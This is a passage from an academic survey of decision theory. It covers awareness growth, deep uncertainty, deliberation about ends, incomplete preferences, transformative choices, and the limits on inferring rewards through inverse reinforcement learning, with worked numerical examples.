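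Steele and Stefánsson consider a weaker principle, *Awareness Rigidity*, which the physicist does satisfy. If *T* is the narrowest old proposition that covered everything the agent was aware of, then

P⁺(*A* | *T*) = P(*A*)

If the filmgoer thinks of dramas, *T* is "thriller or comedy". If the filmgoer instead thinks about whether the language is easy or difficult, *T* still covers every possibility, so the principle forbids any change in the probability of a thriller. Steele and Stefánsson therefore reject the principle for refinement, but leave open whether a rational person could violate it in cases of expansion.

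### The other tenant and the other tails

Mahtani (2021) uses two cases in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* to raise a different difficulty. In the first, a guest in Bob's flat hears someone singing in the shower. Bob is a tenant and his landlord lives there too, so the guest gives each of them a probability of one-half of being the singer. Then it occurs to her that there may be another tenant. In the second case, someone about to toss a fair ten-pence coin believes that the tails side always shows a lion. She then learns that some ten-pence coins show Stonehenge instead.

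| | First possibility | Old version of the second | New version of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singer, before | Landlord 0.5 | Bob 0.5 | |
| Singer, after | Landlord 0.4 | Bob 0.4 | Other tenant 0.2 |
| Coin, before | Heads 0.5 | Lion 0.5 | |
| Coin, after | Heads 0.5 | Lion 0.4 | Stonehenge 0.1 |

The numbers are only illustrative, but the pattern seems right. The guest should keep the ratio of "landlord" to "Bob" and let "tenant" become more probable. The person with the coin should keep the ratio of "heads" to "tails" and let "lion" become less probable. Reverse Bayesianism requires both ratios to stay the same in both cases, which is possible only if the new possibility gets a probability of zero.

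Before the change, the two cases have the same structure and the same numbers, so no rule that uses only those numbers and their logical relations can give the right answer in both. Steele and Stefánsson had suggested in an earlier manuscript that the rule apply only where the new possibility is irrelevant to the comparison, which handles the tenant case. But in the coin case, this version still requires "heads" and "lion" to stay equal, so a new picture on the tails side would raise the probability of tails. The coin case also seems to settle the question they left open about Awareness Rigidity, because the probability of heads given "heads or lion" rises from 0.5 to 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56.

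Mahtani argues that people have attitudes to possibilities they aren't conscious of. A guest on her first visit to what looks like communal housing would be only mildly surprised to meet another tenant, while an old friend who has often stayed in the same small flat would be astonished, even if neither had ever considered the possibility. If these dispositions count as probabilities, ordinary conditionalisation can explain many apparent cases of awareness growth. This is plausible for tenants and coins, but it is less plausible that a physicist in 1850 had such an attitude to relativity. Mahtani sets aside cases that may involve radically new concepts.

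Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, replies that awareness grows in two stages, in which the agent first revises the set of possibilities she has in mind and then extends her beliefs to the revised set. Roussos argues that we need a theory of the first stage before we can state a rule such as reverse Bayesianism for the second. Such a theory would help with Mahtani's pair if the first stage represents the guest as having discovered another person and the coin as still having two equally probable sides.

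Other work weakens the rule. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, allow a discovery to rule out states that the agent had thought possible, and Piermont (2019), in *Unforeseen Evidence*, combines new awareness with ordinary learning. Pettigrew (2022), in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, finds that the standard arguments for conditionalisation all support the same rule for responding to evidence but support several different rules for awareness growth. He concludes that rationality constrains our response to new possibilities much less than our response to new evidence.

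*Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* (Schipper, 2025) shows that even a slight doubt can break the rule. Suppose an agent is 90% confident in a prior that gives an event a probability of 1/2, and 10% confident in one that gives it 2/3. She acts on whichever prior she trusts most. When she becomes aware of a new distinction, she can extend the first prior in many ways. If her 90% spreads evenly over ten extensions, each gets 9%. If the second prior has only one extension, it keeps its 10% and becomes the one she trusts most, so the probability she acts on jumps from 1/2 to 2/3. The example also works at 99% confidence, with a hundred extensions. But it depends on her acting on a single prior. If she averaged over all the priors, weighted by her confidence, the probability of the event would not change.

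Another possibility is that people try to keep their old beliefs only as long as they can. In *Causal Persuasion* (2026), an agent who sees new data first tries to expand her model of the world to fit the data, and revises the model only if the data are incompatible with it. The paper cites experimental evidence that this is closer to how people think than Bayesian updating over a set of models.

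### Something I have not thought of

The filmgoer could try to prepare for surprises by adding a column for "something I have not thought of". Philosophers call this a *catch-all*. When she later thought of dramas, she would only have to split that column.

To use the column in a decision, she needs two numbers. Let *q* be its probability and *d* the utility of going to the cinema if it is true. Going is then worth 2.2 × (1 − *q*) + *qd*. If staying at home is still worth 2, she should go only if

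*q* × (2.2 − *d*) < 0.2

She should go if *d* is above −1.8 when *q* = 0.05, or above −17.8 when *q* = 0.01. She has no obvious way to estimate *d*, because she doesn't know what the column contains. She also can't be sure that staying at home is worth 2 in that column, since the unforeseen event might be a gas leak in her kitchen.

The probability sometimes has a basis in experience. In an example of Schipper's, someone draws balls from an urn and expects a red ball with probability 1/2, a blue one with probability 1/4, and a colour she has never seen with probability 1/4. If she has drawn many balls, she can base the last probability on how often new colours have turned up. The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin similarly base the probability of a catch-all on how often an agent has found her awareness to be limited. But relying on past surprises assumes that the next one comes from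 the same sort of process.

Finding a basis for the utility is harder. In *A Bayesian Variant of Shafer's Commonalities For Modelling Unforeseen Events*, Bordley (1993) proposes giving similar utilities to similar events. This works for an unfamiliar kind of film, but the filmgoer must already know something about an event to judge that it resembles familiar ones.

*Unintended Consequences* (2026) avoids describing what is unforeseen. Its agent assigns a probability to each action leading to a surprise, and a value to learning something that makes her abandon her current beliefs. Suppose a routine is worth 2, and an experiment is worth 1.5 if nothing surprising happens. If the experiment has a 0.1 chance of a surprise, it is better than the routine when a surprise is worth more than 6.5. The model shows how such an agent would weigh curiosity against routine, but she has to supply the probability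 and value of a surprise herself.

Steele and Stefánsson also doubt that a catch-all makes sense to the person who uses it. It is supposed to contain everything except the listed possibilities, so she seems to need some grasp of "everything" to understand it. They concede that people have beliefs about many things they can't describe precisely, but deny that rationality requires everyone to include a catch-all. De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that the case against catch-alls fails. On her view, orthodox Bayesianism can treat all awareness growth as refinement, in which people learn to distinguish possibilities they previously lumped together. Even if she is right, the filmgoer still has to find *q* and *d*.

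### Good enough over a wide range

Engineers and policy analysts call it *deep uncertainty* when decision makers don't know, or can't agree on, the probabilities, the options, the outcomes or their value. Many of them have given up looking for the best act. One alternative is *robust satisficing*, which means choosing an act whose result is good enough over as wide a range of conditions as possible.

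Info-gap decision theory, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, is one version. Suppose a farmer must choose between barley and rice without knowing how much rain will fall. The analysis has four steps:

1. The farmer makes a best guess at the unknown quantity. On a scale from 0 to 10, he guesses that rainfall *u* will be 3.
2. He sets a requirement, such as a loss of at most 20.
3. For each crop, he finds how far *u* can move from the guess in either direction before the crop first fails the requirement. This distance is the crop's *robustness*.
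4. He chooses the crop with the greatest robustness.

The figures for barley below come from an example by the mathematician Moshe Sniedovich, and those for rice extend it.

| | Loss | Acceptable if | Robustness, guess 3 | Robustness, guess 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barley | 3 + 5*u* | *u* ≤ 3.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Rice | 34 − 5*u* | *u* ≥ 2.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The farmer should plant barley if he guesses 3 and rice if he guesses 3.2. But barley is acceptable across only 34% of the scale, while rice is acceptable across 72%.

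Sniedovich (2011), in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, objects that the method examines only the neighbourhood of a guess. The guess may be very poor when uncertainty is severe, yet the method ignores how the acts perform far from it. Sniedovich quotes the philosopher Jan Sprenger, who also asks what justifies relying on a single estimate.

The objection undermines the claim that the method copes with severe uncertainty, but it does not show that the farmer should plant rice. A crop that is acceptable over 72% of the scale does not necessarily have a 72% chance of success, because nothing in the problem makes equal intervals of rainfall equally probable, as Bertrand's chords illustrate. Ben-Haim himself warns against reading robustness as a likelihood. If the farmer has good reason to expect rainfall close to 3, local robustness may be what he needs.

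Maximin is a global method, but its result depends on where the scale ends, just as the result of info-gap analysis depends on the guess. Over the whole scale, maximin favours rice, because rice's greatest loss is 34 and barley's is 53. If the scale stopped at 5, barley's greatest loss would be 28 and maximin would favour barley.

### Structuring the decision

Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, argues that decision theorists have concentrated on the choice rule and neglected how to draw up the decision table. He thinks that the deeper the uncertainty, the more of the difficulty lies in drawing up the table.

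One of his examples concerns the reservoirs that supply Boston. Brown and colleagues started with a policy, keeping the existing reservoirs, rather than starting with detailed climate forecasts and then looking for policies. They required the system to have at least a 95% probability of fully meeting demand in any year, and calculated which combinations of temperature and rainfall would make the policy fail. This gives a table with two states, "too dry" and "wet enough", so climate scientists only have to estimate the probabilities of those two. The disadvantage is that "too dry" covers both a reliability of 90% and one of 30%.

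In a Californian study, Groves and Lempert used a water model with 16 uncertain inputs. They had a computer search simulations for simple conditions under which a chosen water policy did badly. The two scenarios they settled on restricted only three of the inputs and contained 75% of the failures, but nearly 40% of the simulations inside the scenarios were not failures. They accepted these errors to get a description that officials could understand.

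Both tables are designed around one favoured policy, so they may be less suitable for judging its rivals. One possible remedy, described by Helgeson, is to repeat the analysis with a different policy at the centre. Decision theorists usually expect people to settle on one table through deliberation before they choose a policy.

A study of four reservoirs in Vietnam's Red River basin supports Helgeson's claim that the structure of a problem matters separately from the decision rule. Quinn and colleagues looked for operating procedures that no alternative beat on hydropower, water for farms and flood protection for Hanoi all at once. Even slightly different formulations of the problem produced significantly different shortlists.

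Advice about structure can also conflict. Bradley and Steele recommend giving low priority to factors whose values are very uncertain. The Californian method tends to keep such factors, because factors with a wider range of values have more influence on whether a policy fails. Helgeson suggests that the right structure may depend on the choice rule people intend to use afterwards, in which case they can't settle one before the other.

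### Choosing how to choose

If the recommendation depends on the structure and the rule, choosing them is also a decision. The filmgoer who wonders whether to include a catch-all could draw up a second table, whose acts are "use the catch-all" and "leave it out". That table needs its own states, probabilities, utilities and rule, and some of these may be missing too. She could draw up a third table to help with the second, and so on without end.

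This regress doesn't prevent people from acting, because they can follow a rule without first deciding to follow it. If she had to complete every higher level before acting on a lower one, she would never act. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued similarly in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that if every intelligent act required a previous intelligent act of planning, nobody could ever begin. But the fact that people can act this way is no evidence that the rule they start with is a good one.

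Savage could not state criteria for selecting a small world, and suspected that the choice was a matter of judgement and experience. This is less reassuring for someone facing a unique decision than for someone whose problems recur, such as a water engineer, who can compare many past models with what happened later.

The regress can also stop because further thought takes too much effort. Bradley treats the framing of a decision as a compromise between the quality of the choice and the effort of making it. Estimating the value of further thought seems to require another model, but sometimes a simple limit is enough. In the filmgoer's table, staying at home is worth 2 and the best possible evening at the cinema is worth 3. Whatever the probabilities are, thinking further can't improve on staying at home by more than 1. If the effort would outweigh that gain, she should stop and stay at home.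 But the limit comes from her table, and an unlisted state could make the possible gain larger. The argument therefore works best in small worlds and worst when she fears a disaster she hasn't thought of.

She also doesn't have to choose between models that lead to the same decision. If staying at home were worth only 1, going would be the better choice in both of her original tables. When models lead to different decisions, moving up a level may reproduce the disagreement, as averaging Bertrand's three methods did.

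The remaining option is to use a default. Helgeson reports two suggestions by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson for an unfinished list of options. People can choose from the options they have, or postpone the decision and look for more, perhaps with a temporary measure in the meantime. A default ends the regress because people agree not to reopen the question each time. They can defend it because it takes little effort, is predictable or is easy to reverse, without claiming that it is optimal. But one regulator may allow a new chemical until somebody shows that it is harmful, while another may ban it until somebody shows that it is safe. If the evidence never settles the matter, the choice of default decides whether people are exposed to the chemical.

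## Ends that are settled only in the course of deliberating

The filmgoer overlooked dramas, but she knew how much she would enjoy a thriller. In other decisions, the objective itself is missing. A graduate may want a good career without knowing what would count as one, and two neighbours may want a fair settlement of their dispute without knowing what would be fair.

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle held that people deliberate about means, not ends. A doctor doesn't ask whether to heal, nor an orator whether to persuade. Each assumes the end and looks for a way to reach it. If he is right, deliberation always starts from an objective, and the graduate will have to get hers some way other than by deliberating.

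### Working out what an end amounts to

The philosopher Aurel Kolnai disagreed in *Deliberation is of Ends* (1962). Others have argued that Aristotle's own words leave room for Kolnai's view. The Greek phrase that translators often render as "means" is literally "things towards the end", and Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, finds two notions in it. Something can be "towards" an end by causing it, as a drug causes pain relief, or by being part of what achieving the end consists in, as a swim may be part of a good holiday. Someone who wants a satisfying profession usually has to work out what would count as one before she can look for ways to get it.

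*Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation about Ends* (Cammack, 2013) argues that this reading erases Aristotle's distinction, because if working out what counts as the end is deliberation about means, then "deliberation about ends" no longer refers to anything. On her account, Aristotle used "deliberation" only for reasoning about what is in our power, and he thought that nature, not choice, makes human beings aim at flourishing. When he investigates what flourishing is, he uses verbs such as "consider", "examine" and "define", but never "deliberate". Her reading still allows people to reason about what a vague end amounts to. The harder question is whether such reasoning can go well or badly.

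### From a vague end to a specified one

*Specificationism* (Millgram, 2008) describes Aramis, a transport system on which French public bodies and the firm Matra spent about half a billion francs in the 1970s and 1980s. It was meant to carry each passenger to her destination without changes or intermediate stops. Many commuters would like that idea, but somebody had to decide what to build before any supplier could bid to make a part.

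The graduate is in a similar position. She wants a good career, but at first she can't tell from this which job advertisements to answer. She notices that she wouldn't call a career good if the work bored her, however well it paid. Then she remembers a summer job that interested her but seemed of no use to anyone, and decides that her work must also help other people. Her father is ill, so she wants to live within an hour of him. Her end is now "interesting work that helps other people, within an hour of my father's house", and she can act on it.

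Richardson (1994), in *Specifying ends*, treats specification as a relation between two ends. Roughly, every way of achieving the new end must also count as achieving the old one, and the new end must add relevant detail, such as where, when, how or for whom. "Getting rich" doesn't specify "a good career" if a rich person can have a bad one. Each specification rules out some completions of the graduate's problem, but hers leaves many, because it doesn't settle how much interest she should give up for a given gain in usefulness.

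Richardson also holds that the ends people start with can have exceptions. The graduate may decide that a good career can wait while her father needs full-time care. A completion has to agree with everything in the original statement, so by making this exception she revises her problem as well as completing it.

### Better and worse specifications

Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, acknowledge that this kind of reflection has no straightforward criteria for success, and that it is often unclear when it is finished. Many social scientists conclude that nobody can reason about final ends. Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, defines instrumentalism as the doctrine that our choice of means can be more or less rational but our ends can't.

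Yet Fehige's own account of ends suggests a test. He proposes that something is dear to a person if fully representing it to herself would please her, and he would refine this to exclude cases in which she is drugged, half asleep or in a foul mood. The graduate could imagine an ordinary week in each of two careers and see which she is gladder to think of. If she imagined the weeks accurately, she would discover something about herself that ranks the two specifications, even though she has never stated an objective.

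Another test of a specification is how well it fits the graduate's other ends. *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, Richardson's doctoral dissertation, raises the worry that people might specify their ends arbitrarily, and points out that other ends, perhaps conflicting ones, bear on how best to specify any one of them. The graduate's concern for her father ruled out a career of long expeditions before she had ranked anything. But several specifications may fit equally well.

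Fit can also be unstable, as *Practical Reasoning Through Coherent Goal Specification* (2001) warns. Suppose the graduate scores how well two specifications fit the rest of her life, and a career in research gets 5.0 while one in public service gets 4.9. A friend moves to the town where she would do public service, which raises that career's score to 5.1, so she switches to it. When the friend leaves, she switches back. A tiny change in the data has produced a large change in the solution, so her method fails Hadamard's third condition. She could stabilise the method as Tikhonov did, by adding a penalty for departing from the specification she already has. With a penalty of 1, she would stay in research, but she would have stayed in public service if she had started there.

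Followers of Wiggins may not be troubled by the lack of a formula. Chappell (2022), reviewing Wiggins's *Needs, Values, Truth*, observes that if practical reasoning were calculation, there would be truths about what to do but no need for wisdom, because information and arithmetic would be enough. Still, a person who appeals to wisdom must give a reason for her specification if she wants others to accept it.

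### Utility without a stated goal

A decision theorist can reply that the graduate doesn't need to define "a good career". A utility function is not a goal that her preferences serve. It only represents those preferences in numbers. If she can compare any two jobs, and her comparisons are consistent, we can give each job a score equal to the number of jobs on the list that it is at least as good as, counting itself. If she prefers research to running a clinic and running a clinic to selling insurance, the scores are 3, 2 and 1. Maximising utility then just means choosing the job she likes best. (To compare gambles as well, we need further assumptions and a finer scale.)

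Bradley adds that the theory doesn't require anyone to have fundamental values from which her other preferences follow. It requires her preferences between acts to fit the value she places on their consequences, and she may revise those values. This is a good reply in many cases, since people often choose between two flats, for example, without being able to define what makes a flat good.

But the reply relies on the *completeness axiom*, which requires that for any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. The graduate may simply have no view about how research compares with running a clinic. Bradley thinks Bayesian theory is essentially right for people who have reached a judgement on everything relevant, but denies that reason requires us to have opinions about everything. The mathematician Robert Aumann thought completeness was perhaps the most questionable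 axiom of utility theory, even as an ideal, and in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) he worked out what remains of the theory without it.

One way to save the axiom is to infer her preferences from her behaviour, so that whichever job she eventually takes counts as the one she preferred. But as Wallace and Kiesewetter note, almost anything a person does can then count as maximising utility, and a requirement that nobody can break gives no guidance. The economist Michael Mandler has argued that completeness and transitivity, the two usual conditions on preference, need different defences. If preferences are whatever choices reveal, they are complete, but it is hard to show that they must be transitive (so that anyone who prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z* prefers *x* to *z*). If they are judgements about what would be better, transitivity is plausible but completeness isn't.

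### Two standards and no best job

Suppose the graduate has three offers, and scores each for how interesting the work is and how much good it does:

| Job | Interest | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| A: research on ferns | 5 | 1 |
| B: running a rural vaccination service | 1 | 5 |
| C: designing slot machines | 4 | 0 |

She prefers one job to another only if it is at least as good by both standards and better by at least one. She can then rule out C, because A is better by both. She prefers no job on the list to A or B, so both are *undominated*. But neither is best, because neither is at least as good as the other by both standards.

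Her lack of preference between A and B is different from indifference. Let A⁺ be the same research post as A with a few public lectures added, scoring 5.1 and 1.1. She prefers A⁺ to A. If A and B were equally good, she should also prefer A⁺ to B, but A⁺ is still much less useful than B, and she has no preference between them. No single utility function can represent this exactly. Giving B a higher or lower number than A implies a preference she doesn't have, and giving them the same number implies that she prefers A⁺ to B.

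Aumann's solution is a function that represents her preferences in one direction only. Whenever she prefers one option to another, it gets a higher number, but a higher number doesn't always mean that she prefers it. For example, let *w* be a weight between 0 and 1 on interest, and 1 − *w* the weight on usefulness. The jobs then score

A: 1 + 4*w*
B: 5 − 4*w*
C: 4*w*

A scores higher than C with every such weight, which matches her own ranking. With *w* = 0.6, A scores 3.4 and B scores 2.6, and with *w* = 0.4, A scores 2.6 and B scores 3.4. Maximising any one of these functions leads her to an undominated job, but which job depends on a weight she hasn't chosen. Later economists have instead kept a set of utility functions, and counted one option as preferred to another only if every function in the set gives it a higher value.

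A fourth job, D, is a compromise that scores 2.5 on both standards. It is undominated, since A is less useful and B less interesting. But no weight makes D best, because for every *w* either A or B scores at least 3. So a rule that permits every undominated job permits D, while a rule that permits only jobs that are best under some weight forbids it. If we also let her judge a job by its lower score, D comes first. She therefore has to decide what kinds of completion to consider before she can ask what her completions have in common.

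### The money pump

Some philosophers argue that incomplete preferences are irrational because they expose a person to a sure loss. Suppose the graduate has accepted A⁺. She has no preference between A⁺ and B, so she may agree to trade A⁺ for B. She also has no preference between B and A, so she may then trade B for A. She now has A, although she could have kept A⁺, which is better by both her standards. If she will pay to get A⁺ back, the process can start again, which is why philosophers call it a *money pump*. The original three jobs allow a similar sequence, from A to B to C.

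Her defenders point out that she can refuse either swap. If she had circular preferences, like the traveller's among the bus, walking and cycling, she would want to make every swap. Advocates of completeness, such as Johan Gustafsson in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), think it is bad enough if rationality permits every step towards a result that is worse by her own standards.

She can also protect herself by remembering what she has given up. After exchanging A⁺ for B, she refuses anything worse than A⁺, including A. This policy makes her choice between B and A depend on offers that are no longer open, whereas many decision theorists think that only the future should matter. But people commonly treat their past decisions as fixed unless something important changes, as the philosopher Michael Bratman has emphasised, and they would get little done if they reopened every question each day.

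She may have taken B in the first exchange because she had decided that usefulness matters more, with *w* below about 0.49. In that case she now prefers B to A and has no reason to swap again. But if she took B on a whim, she has learned nothing about her values, and only the policy of remembering protects her.

The argument may give her a reason to choose as if her preferences were complete, but it doesn't give her a reason to adopt any particular weight, because a person who always favours interest is as safe from the pump as one who always favours usefulness.

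### On a par

The philosopher Ruth Chang doubts that A and B are incomparable. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), she proposes that one option can be *on a par* with another, rather than better, worse or equally good. Her argument uses a chain of small improvements. In the graduate's case, the chain starts with a dreary research post that scores 0.5 for interest and 1 for usefulness, and is clearly worse than B. The post then becomes more interesting in steps of 0.1 until it is A. Chang holds that such a small change by one standard can't make two comparable options incomparable. If so, A and B are comparable. Neither is better, and they aren't equal, because A⁺ doesn't beat B. So they must stand in some fourth relation.

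The graduate's rule does have a step of this kind. B dominates a post scoring (1, 1) but not one scoring (1.1, 1). Chang has a point here, because the second post is surely also worse than B, and a rule that can't rank them is too strict. But her argument resembles the ancient puzzle in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap. John Broome and others think that hard comparisons are vague, so it is indeterminate whether A is better than B, and making "better" more precise would rank the two. Chang thinks "on a par" is already the full answer.

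Chang has also argued that when options are on a par, a person can commit herself to one of them and thereby give herself a reason to choose it. If the graduate commits herself to the vaccination service, she has a reason to turn down research. Wallace and Kiesewetter describe a general worry that such views would let people create reasons just by adopting ends they had no reason to adopt. Chang's proposal is more limited, since a commitment creates a reason only when the options are already on a par. A commitment wouldn't help the graduate justify C while A is available.

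### Experiences that change the person choosing

So far, the graduate has known what each job is like. The philosopher L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), considers choices where people can't know this. Paul argues that someone who has never had a child can't know what being a parent will be like for her, and that becoming one may also change what she cares about. Fehige's test is no use to her, because she can't fully represent parenthood to herself until she is a parent.

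A decision theorist can treat this as one more uncertainty. Suppose a childless life is worth 5 to her, and reports from parents like her suggest a 0.6 probability that parenthood would be worth 9 and a 0.4 probability that it would be worth 2. The expected utility of parenthood is then 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.2, which is more than 5, so she should have the child.

Paul objects that this replaces the woman's own view of her future with statistics about other people, in a decision that ought to be her own. Paul suggests that people ask instead whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they will become. That can't be the whole answer, because someone who lost a leg would discover these things too. The woman still needs assurance that the new life is unlikely to be awful, and she may have to get it from other people's reports.

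Another difficulty is that the reports come from people whom parenthood has already changed. The figure of 9 may be how much she would value the life once she had become a parent, while by her present standards the life may be worth much less. The calculation doesn't show which figure belongs in the table.

Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), argues that people often acquire new values gradually and on purpose. A student who takes a course to learn to love classical music doesn't love it yet, but she wants more than a good grade. She acts for the sake of a value that she knows she grasps only partly, and expects to understand her reason better once she has learned more. Callard calls such a reason *proleptic*. The graduate could specify her end by drawing on judgements she already had about boring and useless work, whereas the student is taking the course partly to acquire the judgements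 she would need.

The student's choice to enrol can be described well enough as a means to satisfying an ordinary preference for becoming a music lover. But she can't state in advance exactly what would satisfy that preference. She would probably refuse a pill that made her enjoy any noise at all, even though it would give her pleasure in symphonies, because she wants to hear what is good in them, which she can't yet explain.

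### Adding up one's selves

Richard Pettigrew treats such choices formally in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He proposes that a person who expects her values to change should maximise a weighted average of the utilities of her past, present and future selves. Suppose the graduate gave interest a weight of 0.75 as a student and has now settled on 0.5. She would come to value what her chosen career offers, so the weight would rise to 0.8 if she took up research and fall to 0.2 if she ran the vaccination service.

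| | Past self (counts for 0.2) | Present self (0.3) | Later self (0.5) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: research | 4 | 3 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| B: vaccination service | 2 | 3 | 4.2 | 3.4 |

Her later self would approve of either choice, so asking which job she will be glad of doesn't help. The method recommends research only because it gives some weight to her student self, and without that weight A and B tie. Pettigrew argues that past selves deserve some weight because people benefit from sacrifices their earlier selves made. The graduate might reply that she has outgrown her old enthusiasms.

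The method also requires the different selves' ratings to be on a common scale. If the later self who runs the vaccination service cares more intensely, so that her 4.2 equals 5.2 on the scale the others use, B's total rises to 3.9, which is the highest. If designing slot machines would leave her so contented that her later self rated that job at 6, C's total would be 0.2 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 4.2. By this method she should then choose C, although her past and present selves both rate it below A. She could give less weight to later selves whose values are very unlike her present ones, but that would also give less weight to the parent or the music lover she hopes to become.

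Wallace and Kiesewetter mention the philosopher Derek Parfit's challenge to any theory that counts future desires. If a person must consider desires she doesn't have yet, why not also those of other people? More basically, Pettigrew's formula also requires each self to have a utility function already. The graduate got hers by settling on equal weights. If she hadn't, the column for her present self would have no definite entries.

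The organisation theorist James March thought choice theory should make room for people whose ends are not yet settled. In *Bounded Rationality, Ambiguity, and the Engineering of Choice* (1978), he pointed out that a rational choice requires guessing both the consequences of an act and how the person will feel about them when they arrive. Theorists had studied the first guess at length, but usually assumed that preferences were stable, precise, consistent and unaffected by the choices they guided. March observed that people cultivate new tastes, leave conflicts between their goals unresolved, and adopt goals they expect to revise. He argued that this is often intelligent, and not a mistake for advisers to correct. Someone who fixes a precise objective too early may hold herself to values she would have outgrown. In an organisation, a precise measure of performance also gives people a reason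 to score well on it whether or not doing so serves its purpose.

Ambiguity also has a drawback. If the graduate can redefine "a good career" whenever she likes, whatever job she ends up in will count as one. She can limit this by writing down, before she starts, what would make her leave.

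## Formal limits on writing down or inferring an objective

March wrote about people whose goals are still unsettled. Suppose instead that a woman has a settled, consistent objective that ranks every outcome. Anyone who acts for her, such as a contractor, a government or a computer program, still has to find out what it is. They can infer it from what she does or ask her to write it down. Several theorems limit what either method can achieve.

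### Working backwards from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. A computer looks for the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that earns the highest total reward. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from a policy and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Economists have long done something similar. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a study that inferred what Danish car buyers want and used the result to predict the effects of tax rates Denmark had never tried.

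*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, introduced machine learning to the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour. Ng and Russell noted that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Even a reward of zero everywhere fits whatever a person does, because it makes every policy optimal. They suggested choosing the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin, which is a form of regularisation.

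*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that the zero reward no longer fits all behavior if people choose with some randomness. In the usual model, the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value, so better actions are more common but no action is impossible. Someone with a reward of zero everywhere would pick tea and coffee equally often. Someone who picks tea nine times in ten must value tea about 2.2 more than coffee (the natural logarithm of 9), in units set by how random her choices are.

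Decisions with later consequences are still ambiguous. Suppose the woman can stay at home or walk to a tea room, and she values a reward an hour from now at 0.9 of the same reward now. Here are two reward functions she might have:

| | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |
| Walk to the tea room | −1 | 8 |
| Stay in the tea room | 1 | 0 |
| Walk home | −1 | −11 |

Under the first function, she dislikes the walk and enjoys the tea room, so going there and staying is worth −1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 8. Under the second, she loves the walk and gets nothing from the tea room, and going there and staying is again worth 8. Both functions give the same difference in value between her options, so even her random lapses would be the same.

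To get the second function from the first, we choose a number *h* for each place, here 0 for home and 10 for the tea room, and add

0.9 × *h*(next place) − *h*(present place)

to each reward. Walking to the tea room gains 9, and staying there loses 1. Any choice of *h* would work. This is called *potential shaping*, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that for people who choose in this random way, no other changes to the reward leave behaviour the same. Their counting argument is easy to check here. The table has four unknown rewards, but behaviour supplies only two numbers, how often she leaves home and how often she leaves the tea room. The two missing numbers are the two values of *h*. Watching her for longer doesn't help, because it only measures the same two frequencies more accurately.

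Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find that this ambiguity is harmless if people use the inferred reward in the environment where they inferred it. It can matter a great deal in a new environment. Suppose the tea room closes and the path now loops back to the woman's own front door. With the first reward function she stays at home, and with the second she walks round the loop all day, earning 8 on each lap.

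### Assumptions that recover a reward

One way to remove the ambiguity is to assume we know the reward for one action in each place. If staying at home is worth 0 and staying in the tea room is worth 1, only the first column of the table fits. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses a constraint of this general kind to pick one reward from those that fit. But Rawat and Rust warn that if the assumption is wrong, the inferred rewards can be wrong even though they fit the behaviour perfectly.

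More varied evidence can replace that assumption. Cao and colleagues prove that we can recover a person's reward, up to an added constant, by watching her act in two sufficiently different environments or while discounting the future at two different rates. Observing the woman when the tea room is closed would be useful, because if she stays at home, she doesn't have the second reward function. The theorem requires her reward to be the same in both environments, and the observer must know how random her choices are and where each action leads.

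A person's choices also depend on where she believes her actions will lead. Economists often assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, and infer their preferences on that basis. Rawat and Rust also describe a study of professional tennis players that instead assumed the server wants to win the game, and inferred what servers believe about their chances of winning with each direction of serve. Each approach had to assume either beliefs or preferences to infer the other.

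Other researchers try to recover less than the true reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement*, propose averaging over rewards that fit the behaviour. This gives a definite recommendation for a new environment, but an average needs weights, and an infinite set of rewards, like the chords in Bertrand's paradox, has no single natural weighting. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers people who respond to another player's strategy. When the evidence doesn't determine the exact reward, it looks for one that predicts approximately the same responses.

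### Tea, coffee and habit

So far, we have assumed that the observer knows how the woman turns her wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, a rule that turns rewards into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases. They prove that any reward function fits any pattern of behaviour when paired with a suitable planner.

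Suppose a guest always picks tea over coffee. Here are three explanations:

| | Reward from tea | Reward from coffee | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent tea lover | 1 | 0 | Picks whatever she likes more |
| Perverse coffee lover | −1 | 0 | Picks whatever she likes less |
| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | Picks tea regardless |

Suppose a guest chooses tea over coffee. She may prefer tea and choose competently, prefer coffee and choose perversely, or have no preference. A host who wants to please her should serve tea in the first case, coffee in the second, and either in the third. Watching her in other environments can't distinguish the first two explanations, because reversing both her preferences and her way of choosing leaves her behaviour the same everywhere.

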